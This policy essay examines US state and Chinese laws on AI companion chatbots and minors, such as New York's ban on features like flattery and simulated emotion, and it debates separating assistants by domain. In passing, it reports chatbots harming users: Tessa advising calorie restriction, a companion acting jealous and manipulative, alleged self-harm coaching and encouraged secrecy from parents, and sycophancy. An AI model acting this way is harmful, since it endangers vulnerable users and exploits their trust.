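ChatGPT probably meets this definition. It has a memory, and OpenAI has published counts of conversations about relationships and of users who seem too attached to it. OpenAI could argue that holding a friendly conversation isn't the same as meeting someone's social needs, but there is a good deal of evidence against this from its own users.

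The duties are fairly light. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and suggestions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Injured people can also sue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right to sue has drawn attention because the damages could be large.

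New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, has a narrower definition. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead*, it covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A developer could try to keep a general assistant outside this definition by stopping it from asking how the user feels.

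Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI, and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to help. Ten have extra protections for minors.

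Most of these laws cover only chatbots that have human-like traits and sustain a relationship. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska instead cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which describes a general assistant well. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt business bots or bots with other narrow functions.

Connecticut's rule for minors is the most demanding of the twelve. A company may not offer them a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, which include offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. Language models can produce almost anything occasionally, so a literal reading could stop companies from offering most general assistants to minors in Connecticut. It could also discourage testing, because a developer that never tested its bot might try to argue that a harmful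 conversation was unforeseeable, but one that found 20 in 50,000 simulated conversations can hardly say that about the next.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator drafted rules on human-like AI that also based coverage on what a service does. The draft applied to services that simulate a human personality and way of communicating and interact with people emotionally. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor used a service for emotional companionship. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a human had to take over the conversation.

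This last duty would be very hard to meet at ChatGPT's scale, though a small companion app could comply much more easily. OpenAI's estimate implies that 1.5 million people per billion users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. If a human spent half an hour with each, that would take 750,000 hours, or nearly 19,000 staff working 40 hours a week.

### New York's list of unsafe features

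New York's second law, S9051B, regulates features of the conversation itself. Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and the Senate's website lists it as chapter 368 of that year's laws (Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026)).

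The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Nothing in this definition depends on marketing, human-like traits or a lasting relationship, so it plainly includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies may not provide any of twelve features to minors:

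- suggesting that the chatbot is human or alive, or feels human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- presenting answers as its personal opinions, even when the user requests them, or making emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- bringing up the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what they wrote
- using health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session
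- misleading minors about the chatbot being a machine without feelings
- any other feature the attorney general identifies by regulation as simulating companionship or deceiving minors
- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professionals and suitable adults
- putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safeguards
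- sexually explicit material

The prohibition also protects users whose age the company hasn't checked. An adult who says they are 40 still gets the children's version, because the law accepts a user's stated age only when they say they are a minor. Companies must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous. Adults who want a warmer assistant must complete one of these checks.

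Some of the bill's rules became looser as it moved through the legislature, and others became stricter. The New York State Senate's original text from January 2026 would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". It would also have let injured people sue, with a presumption in some self-harm cases that the chatbot had contributed. Legislators dropped both provisions. The original rule on flattery applied only when a chatbot put flattery above the user's safety. The final version has no such condition, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, so a chatbot that says "That's a smart question" might now break the law.

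Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The state can also seek the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. Total penalties depend heavily on what counts as one violation, because the law applies to features that produce the listed behaviour "at any point" in a conversation.

Suppose 200,000 children in New York each have ten conversations a week with an assistant, and it flatters them in one conversation in 1,000. If each lapse counts as a violation, the company would commit 2,000 a week, with a maximum penalty of $50 million. The company would answer that the law prohibits design features, and that a rare mistake isn't a feature. The law's text allows either reading. Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit,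 has also raised the question of whether a single unexpected output would be a violation.

### Why a homework bot may not be exempt

The law exempts chatbots that companies offer solely for customer service or solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance". Both exemptions apply only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. Systems that businesses use internally are exempt even if they can respond on other topics.

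A general assistant can't qualify for the exemption, and even a narrow one may struggle to. The single-purpose assistants that Lei and colleagues tested often strayed from their topic. Newer models may do better, but "unable" is a high standard for a system that can usually discuss almost anything. The standard could also be dangerous. If a student tells a research bot that they want to die, the bot needs to respond to that, but a company worried about losing its exemption might prevent it. A court would probably accept a fixed message with a helpline number, although the text doesn't provide for one.

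Business groups object that the law is too broad. The Business Council argued against an earlier version in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, saying it would cover educational and research tools that help minors every day. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says that companies may have to restrict tutoring and coding assistants and that the law's vague wording raises free speech concerns. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined (ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)).

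Supporters included general assistants deliberately. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) argues that even more young people use these than companion products, and that they can do the same kinds of harm. It adds that children who start with schoolwork and move on to personal subjects are more likely to treat the answers as advice from a trusted friend. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports some evidence for the first point. It cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The second point fits interviews in which adults moved from practical questions to emotional ones, but those interviews can't show how children judge the answers.

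### The peanut allergy

One objection to the rule on past disclosures comes from a Future of Privacy Forum example, which Brinsa recounts. A child mentions a peanut allergy to a chatbot and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. Under the rule, the chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier conversation to warn the child.

The bill's supporters have defended the rule only in general terms. Common Sense Media counts "user data retention" among the features that simulate companionship. On this view, an assistant that remembers a child's secrets seems more like a friend, and the child pays more attention to what it says. This doesn't answer the objection about the allergy, which the child would want the assistant to remember.

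A company could deal with that case in other ways. The assistant could tell every user that the bar contains peanuts, which requires no memory. A parent could also enter the allergy in the account settings, since the rule covers only information "acquired from the user". Both methods would work for allergies because the danger is easy to list in advance.

Mental health is a harder case. If a girl writes on Monday that she wants to die and on Tuesday asks how many painkillers come in a packet, the assistant should treat her question as an emergency because of Monday's message. Read literally, the rule prevents the assistant from using that message. The rule could also affect ChatGPT's alerts to parents, which seem to depend on weeks of earlier conversations. S9051B does leave in place New York's 2025 companion law, which requires procedures for detecting suicidal thoughts, and a court might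 well allow memory for that purpose. But the companion law has a narrower definition, so it may not apply to every assistant that S9051B covers.

The rule against unprompted emotional questions could create a similar problem. If a child writes only that there's no point in revising, it's unclear whether asking about suicide would count as a direct response, so a cautious company might tell its assistant not to ask. The leading models already lose marks in K-Bench's simulated crises for asking too little about how immediate the danger is.

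The evidence for limiting memory is also weaker than that for limiting a friendly manner. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory did much less than relationship-seeking behaviour to make the model seem like a friend. But the participants were adults, and children may react differently.

### California's audits

California passed a second chatbot law, SB 1119, in September 2026, which focuses more on how companies manage risk. Developers must assess the risks to children every year, publish the assessment and submit their products to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Brinsa adds that the law generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour.

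Under this standard, a company could defend itself after a bad reply by showing that it had tested for the problem and tried to fix it. New York's law provides no such defence, though good preparation might persuade the attorney general not to pursue a company. California's approach suits a general assistant better in one respect, because no developer can guarantee what a model will write in billions of conversations. But it also leaves more room for dispute, because companies, auditors and parents may disagree about what is reasonable. An audit can also confirm that a company followed its procedures but miss a kind of conversation that nobody tested.

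How much outsiders learn from the audits will depend on whether auditors see real conversations or only the company's own test results.

### One lonely student under the four tests

Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks ChatGPT for help with chemistry on Monday. He mentions that he has eaten lunch alone since he changed schools and that he can't sleep. ChatGPT replies "I'm glad you told me" and takes him through a breathing exercise. On Tuesday he asks for more help with chemistry, and ChatGPT asks whether lunch was any better before it helps.

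| Test | What matters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose (US device law) | Whether OpenAI offers ChatGPT to treat a condition | Not a medical device |
| Service offered (Illinois) | Whether the exercise is therapy or self-help | Unclear, but riskier if ChatGPT calls itself a therapist |
| Capability (California's SB 243) | Whether ChatGPT can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Probably covered, but it may ask about lunch |
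| Listed features (New York, from January 2027) | What ChatGPT writes and which information it uses | Tuesday's question probably breaks two rules |

In New York, the question about lunch could be a problem because it uses something personal from an earlier session and brings up his feelings when he had asked only about chemistry. Monday's "I'm glad you told me" could also be a problem because it suggests that ChatGPT has emotions. But the company would probably not be liable for any of this if an acceptable age check had wrongly classified him as an adult, as OpenAI's age prediction sometimes does.

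Under the New York law, ChatGPT could still respond on Monday to what he said about lunch, explain how to sleep better and suggest that he talk to a parent or a school counsellor. On Tuesday it would have to wait for him to mention lunch again before asking about it. That might keep him from starting to treat ChatGPT as a friend, or it might mean that nobody asks him about lunch.

In Connecticut, the outcome would depend more on what else ChatGPT could have said than on this conversation. If harmful replies of the listed kinds are reasonably foreseeable, OpenAI may not be able to offer him ChatGPT at all, even for help with chemistry.

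### Suits and inquiries under general consumer law

Regulators can also use consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices whatever the product is, so they don't have to decide whether ChatGPT is a companion, a therapist or a medical device.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children, and how they make money from users' engagement. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC said it was studying chatbots that act as companions, but only Character Technologies was mainly a companion company. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, and the orders themselves don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

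State attorneys general have gone further, with eight states suing OpenAI in October 2026 for allegedly breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to ABC News. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT pushes teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'*). OpenAI replied that it has already built in protections for children and will keep improving the model. These are still allegations, as are those in the Raine family's separate suit, which relies mainly on product liability.

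The states' suits cover medical advice, paranoia and teenagers' secrets in one product, which would be difficult under a law written for a single domain. But the states have to prove that OpenAI misled people or treated them unfairly, and a suit usually comes after the harm. OpenAI avoids regulation under device law by not claiming that ChatGPT treats illness, but if it claims that ChatGPT is safe for children and this turns out to be false, the claim can become evidence of deception under consumer law.

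## Should assistants be limited domain by domain?

The main argument for domain-specific limits is that people expect different things from a tutor, a therapist, a friend and a salesperson. If one assistant plays all four roles, neither the user nor the developer can be sure which expectations it should meet. Supporters of limits add that a therapist is not allowed to also be a client's lover or salesman, and that a product with one purpose is easier for developers to test and for users to consent to.

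### Four roles with different duties

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) sorts what people in a relationship do for each other into four functions. Care means helping someone because they need it, without expecting anything in return. Transaction means exchanging benefits and keeping count. Hierarchy means one person has authority over the other. Mating covers sex and romance. Each kind of relationship calls for some of these functions and excludes others. Friends look after each other, usually without keeping count as a shop and its customers do. A teacher has authority over pupils and a duty to care for them, but must never pursue a romance with them.

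The same reply can therefore be right in one role and wrong in another. In the paper's example, a user tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have no one to talk to. The chatbot answers that it can't discuss their personal life and suggests they look for help elsewhere. This would look like a fault in a wellness app, but would be easier to accept from a maths tutor or a financial adviser. The same reply is hard to judge when it comes from ChatGPT, because OpenAI offers ChatGPT for any task.

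Sometimes the duties conflict. Suppose a student who is close to tears asks an assistant for the answer to question four. A friend might just give it to them, but a tutor should offer a hint instead, because the student won't learn much otherwise.

Earp and colleagues say that their model describes what people expect and doesn't establish what is right. In an American sample, these expectations predicted people's moral judgements better than kinship or closeness did, but people may expect something different of software. People also often combine roles, as when a colleague is also a friend. The model gives a good reason to make clear which role applies at any moment and to rule out harmful combinations, but it doesn't prove that one product can't play several roles.

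The obvious objection is that the boundaries between subjects are unclear. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users move fluidly between practical and personal conversations, and treats this as a defining feature of emotional use. People whose only task is to support someone also seem to change roles often. *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026) classified what supporters did in 7,515 conversations, such as affirming, reflecting or directing. Human supporters switched between these on 62% of consecutive turns, compared with 36% in conversations between a human and an AI. If good support requires that much flexibility, strictly separating domains could make an assistant worse at it.

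This evidence is weaker than it looks. More than 80% of the material in the human–AI group came from a collection in which human counsellors wrote the supporters' replies and a model rewrote the clients' side, so the 36% may mostly reflect human behaviour rather than AI behaviour. The roles are also much narrower than "tutor" or "seller", so a counsellor can affirm, reflect and direct within ten minutes while still doing the same job.

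Supporters of limits can reply that a rule doesn't have to settle every mixed case. A developer could let a conversation about a divorce go ahead and still keep loan adverts out of it.

### Why a therapist may not also be a salesman

Therapists' professional codes restrict dual relationships, in which a therapist has a second role in a client's life. *Dual Relationships* quotes the code of the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy, under which members should avoid "business or close personal relationships" with clients because these could impair the therapist's judgement or lead to exploitation. American psychologists may not have sex with current clients, or with former ones for at least two years after therapy ends.

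*Professional Boundaries and Ethical Obligations in Saudi Arabia* attributes the danger to divided motives. A therapist who has a second relationship with a client may protect it instead of raising something the client needs to hear. For example, a therapist who also sold a client sleeping pills would have a reason not to notice that the pills weren't working.

A general-purpose assistant can easily end up with both roles, as when someone who has told it about their insomnia asks it to recommend a mattress. Its developer can profit from the recommendation, even though the model itself can't. Earp and colleagues warn that people who think they are in a caring relationship with an ad-funded chatbot may be especially easy to exploit, and that a malicious developer could use a companion to influence what people buy or how they vote. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which explains the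 company's decision to keep Claude free of ads, adds that advertising tends to spread once introduced.

The comparison with human therapists works better for the rule against selling to clients than for the rule against sex with them. The ban on sex protects clients partly from the therapist's own desires, and a model probably has none. But patients often fall in love with their therapists, and Earp and colleagues expect this could happen with AI therapists too. A company that charges a monthly subscription could profit from that attachment even if it showed no adverts.

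Even in therapy, the ban on second roles is partial. The American psychologists' rule, which Lestina quotes, prohibits a second relationship only if it could reasonably be expected to impair the psychologist's work or to risk exploiting or harming the client. By that standard, an assistant that listens to someone's worries could also fix their spreadsheets, but it could not earn a commission on sleeping pills.

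### People who have no one else to ask

A ban on dual roles assumes that the client can go to somebody else, and many people who confide in an assistant can't. Amy Sutton, a British therapist interviewed for TechRadar's *Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful*, believes that AI "fills a vital gap" for people who can't get suitable help or have repeatedly been let down by others. She wants more regulation, but not a ban.

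Professional ethics already allows exceptions where help is scarce. *Professional Boundaries and Ethical Obligations in Saudi Arabia* accepts dual roles in small communities with few therapists, with precautions such as clear consent, defined roles, supervision and limits on how information passes between the roles. In an emergency, American psychologists may provide care outside their competence if no one better is available, but they must stop once the emergency ends or proper help arrives.

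These exceptions suggest a way to answer the access objection. The scarcity of other help is a good reason to let an assistant listen and help, but it hardly justifies letting the developer profit from what users confide. Limiting that profit would leave most of the help in place. It would still have a drawback, because advertising helps pay for the free version, which people without other help are most likely to use.

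An assistant can also lead someone to give up help they already have. Chen Kehan, a Chinese therapist with 20 years' experience, told Sixth Tone's *We Need to Talk About AI* about a client who had an AI analyse transcripts of about a dozen of their sessions. The client concluded from the analysis that Chen didn't like her, and ended the therapy. This is one case, told by the therapist, but it is a reason not to count every conversation with an assistant as a gain in access.

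### What users have agreed to

People who download a companion app have chosen to have a simulated friend, but someone who starts using ChatGPT to write invoices may end up with one a year later without having chosen it. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), participants had trouble forming a stable idea of what a chatbot could do for their mental health because its answers kept shifting between the clinical and the non-clinical. Some people separate these uses themselves, like one participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) who created a separate therapist persona and kept to "professional conversations" with it.

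But many adults like using one assistant for many purposes. The young adults in the co-design study also wanted a single chatbot with several roles, from a more personal version of Google to a therapist who shared their culture. The Australian Psychological Society's *Users of AI chatbot companions* quotes a science student, Ms Cheng, who has set up ChatGPT as a flirtatious character called Chad and uses it "for everything", including friendship, advice, mentorship and some romance for fun. She says she has always known that Chad is "just data", so a ban seems unlikely to protect her from anything.

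OpenAI's Sam Altman appealed to this kind of freedom when he promised to treat adults like adults. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank in Washington, also stresses the benefits. Its *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* argues that companions let people try out sides of their personality they don't feel able to show elsewhere.

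The best reply is that agreeing to use an assistant doesn't mean agreeing to whatever develops from using it. A person may freely choose to use one each evening and still dislike where that has led. Many people with AI partners didn't set out to find one. Sutton adds that companies design most of these tools to keep people coming back rather than to help them move on.

Earp and colleagues suggest letting users decide how many roles one system may combine, as a compromise. They also suggest that users could authorise an AI in advance to overrule them, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. Someone could tell an assistant at noon not to start a romantic conversation after midnight, even if they ask for one then. This respects adults' choices better than a ban does, but it helps only people who anticipate the problem.

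### Is a narrow product easier to test?

A developer has fewer kinds of conversation to test if its product has one job. Earp and colleagues propose that companies publicly declare each product's intended role, so that regulators can assess the product against it. Regular surveys could then show whether users see the product that way. If a company declares that its product is for "any task", regulators have very little to check it against.

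A chatbot given a narrow purpose may not keep to it. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to support people with eating disorders. Tessa told users to restrict calories and monitor their weight, as a weight-loss coach might, and the charity took it offline. Ting and colleagues use the case to distinguish the role a designer prescribes from the role a system enacts. A test has to examine the role the system enacts, regardless of how the product is labelled.

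Researchers can also test how a general assistant handles the boundaries between roles. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) generates messages that subtly blur personal or professional boundaries, for example by comparing the assistant to a human therapist. A good answer makes the assistant's role clear without being dismissive. The companionship benchmark *INTIMA* covers behaviour that can occur on any subject, such as prolonging a conversation after answering the question. A narrower product is easier to test, but developers don't have to limit an assistant to one domain to find out whether it oversteps.

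### Rules that also catch the tutor

Common Sense Media supported New York's ban on certain features in almost any chatbot a child might use. It argues that constant availability and validation speed up children's attachment to a chatbot and can displace their other relationships. It reports that nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had used AI companions by 2025, and that a third found talking to them as satisfying as talking to friends. These figures show that use is widespread, but they do not show that it displaces other relationships.

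The Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, opposed an earlier draft of the law. Its *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) gives the example of an AI tutor that tells a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer", which the draft's ban on personal opinions could have covered. The Business Council expects poorer students to lose most if companies withdraw such tools, because those students use them in place of private tutors.

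Supporters of the law can answer that a tutor doesn't need an opinion to be encouraging. "That's correct, and you showed every step" tells the pupil more than general praise does. The objection is stronger if companies decide that changing their tutors is too risky and stop offering them to children. ITIF similarly predicts that under vague duties, such as a "duty of loyalty" to users, companies that fear being sued may cut more than the law requires.

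The two sides are closer on some details than they appear in public. ITIF accepts rules that make chatbots disclose that they aren't human, restrict reward systems that keep people online, and involve licensed professionals in designing and testing mental health chatbots. It opposes barring a whole age group from AI companions.

### Where refused users go

ITIF also points out that children can get round a ban by using their parents' details or a VPN, which can hide a user's country. Sutton fears that banning companions would just move the problem elsewhere. The alternatives can be bad. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman described a companion that began acting jealous of her boyfriend and sent notifications while she was visiting him, asking why she was with a person instead of it. Another participant's companion turned every subject into something sexual.

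A simple model shows when a ban would backfire. Let s be the share of refused users who move to another product, and let k be how many times as likely that product is to harm them. If the rest come to no harm, the ban reduces the number of people harmed only when

s × k < 1

If the alternative is four times as harmful as the assistant, the ban does more harm than good once over a quarter of users switch to it. The real threshold is lower, because the model leaves out everyone who loses something helpful. Nobody has good estimates of the share of users who would switch (s) or of how much more harmful the alternative is (k).

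China may soon provide some evidence. Its final rules on human-like AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026, exempt work assistants and question-answering tools that don't sustain emotional interaction with users. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, the largest companies responded by removing the personas that users had built and keeping their general assistants. ByteDance and Alibaba did this with Doubao and Qwen, which have some 345 million and 166 million monthly users. Tencent had done the same with Yuanbao two weeks earlier.

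Users of Doubao and Qwen got about ten days' notice. Some had modelled personas on dead relatives. One woman quoted in TechRadar's *China is banning AI generated companions* compared the news to "being told the date of my lover's death". Some parents were relieved. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its own companion app, where minors who switch on a protected mode can talk only to a homework helper and three kinds of teacher. Smaller companion apps kept running. If most users moved to the smaller apps, China has shifted much of the risk to companies that regulators watch less closely, but there are no published figures on where people went.

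### Four designs for one user

Suppose Tom, a self-employed carpenter, uses a general assistant for his invoices. He has had panic attacks since his divorce and is waiting to see a therapist. Most evenings he talks to Ruth, an affectionate character he set up in the same assistant. One day he asks whether he should borrow £15,000 for a new van. The table shows the answer he might get under four designs.

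| Design | Panic attack | Evenings with Ruth | Van loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar therapy and companionship | Refusal and contact details for services | Unavailable | Ordinary answer |
| Bar certain features in every domain | Breathing exercise, with no claim to feel for him | Conversation, but no declarations of love | Answer without flattery about his business |
| Change standards with the subject | Health rules, including questions about his safety | Rules against encouraging dependence | Financial rules, and no sales commission |
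| Separate products | A therapy app | A companion app | An assistant that doesn't know about the panic attacks |

**Barring a domain** would prevent the most dangerous replies on that subject, if the software recognised it. It would also keep the developer from profiting from Tom's distress. But at three in the morning, Tom would get a telephone number when he wanted to talk. This design would look like a poor choice if people whom an assistant refused did worse than similar people whom it helped, or if most of them moved to a riskier app. The MIT and OpenAI trial already provides weak evidence against it, because heavy users who discussed only non-personal subjects also became more dependent, and a ban on therapy and companionship wouldn't apply to them.

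**Barring features in every domain** would reach those users because it doesn't depend on recognising the subject. The assistant couldn't tell Tom that it missed him, whether he was talking to Ruth or asking about an invoice. But Ruth may be the part of the assistant he values most, and Tom is an adult. New York's law will let adults keep such features after an age check, and LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must delete the age data afterwards. Kirk and colleagues' trial found that a reserved manner reduced attachment over a month but didn't improve health. If longer trials also found no benefit to health, people who enjoy a warm assistant would have good reason to object. Parents would also have good reason to object if companies withdrew their AI tutors.

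**Changing standards with the subject** lets one assistant cover every use but asks it to behave like a good professional in each role. Human professionals offer a partial model. American psychologists who have to take on a second role in a court case must explain at the start what people can expect of them, and explain again if that changes. An assistant could tell Tom that it will treat the loan as a financial question and won't use what he told Ruth to sell him anything. OpenAI already does something similar by keeping ads away from conversations about personal health.

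There is some evidence that models can adjust their role from turn to turn. Ting and colleagues gave models guidance before each reply, based on how human supporters tend to move between roles, and this closed 70% to 85% of the gap between the models' mix of roles and the human one. They didn't measure whether the closer match helped users. The design also relies on the assistant noticing each change of subject, and on the developer keeping its promise. It would fail if models often missed the change, or if Tom's evenings with Ruth still affected the advice he got about the loan.

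**Separate products** address that last problem most directly. A loan adviser with no record of Tom's panic attacks can't exploit them, but it also can't suggest that he sleep before borrowing £15,000. Tom would have to explain his situation three times, and the specialist products might be worse. In 2025 tests by Moore and colleagues, commercial therapy bots gave fewer appropriate answers than GPT-4o.

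Separate apps may also have the same owner. ByteDance runs both Doubao and Maoxiang, so it could combine what it learns from the two unless a rule stopped it. A plain assistant can also become a confidant again without any persona. Just Security makes this point about writing and study tools. If Doubao's users still discuss their troubles with the ordinary assistant a year from now, that would be strong evidence against separating the uses by product.
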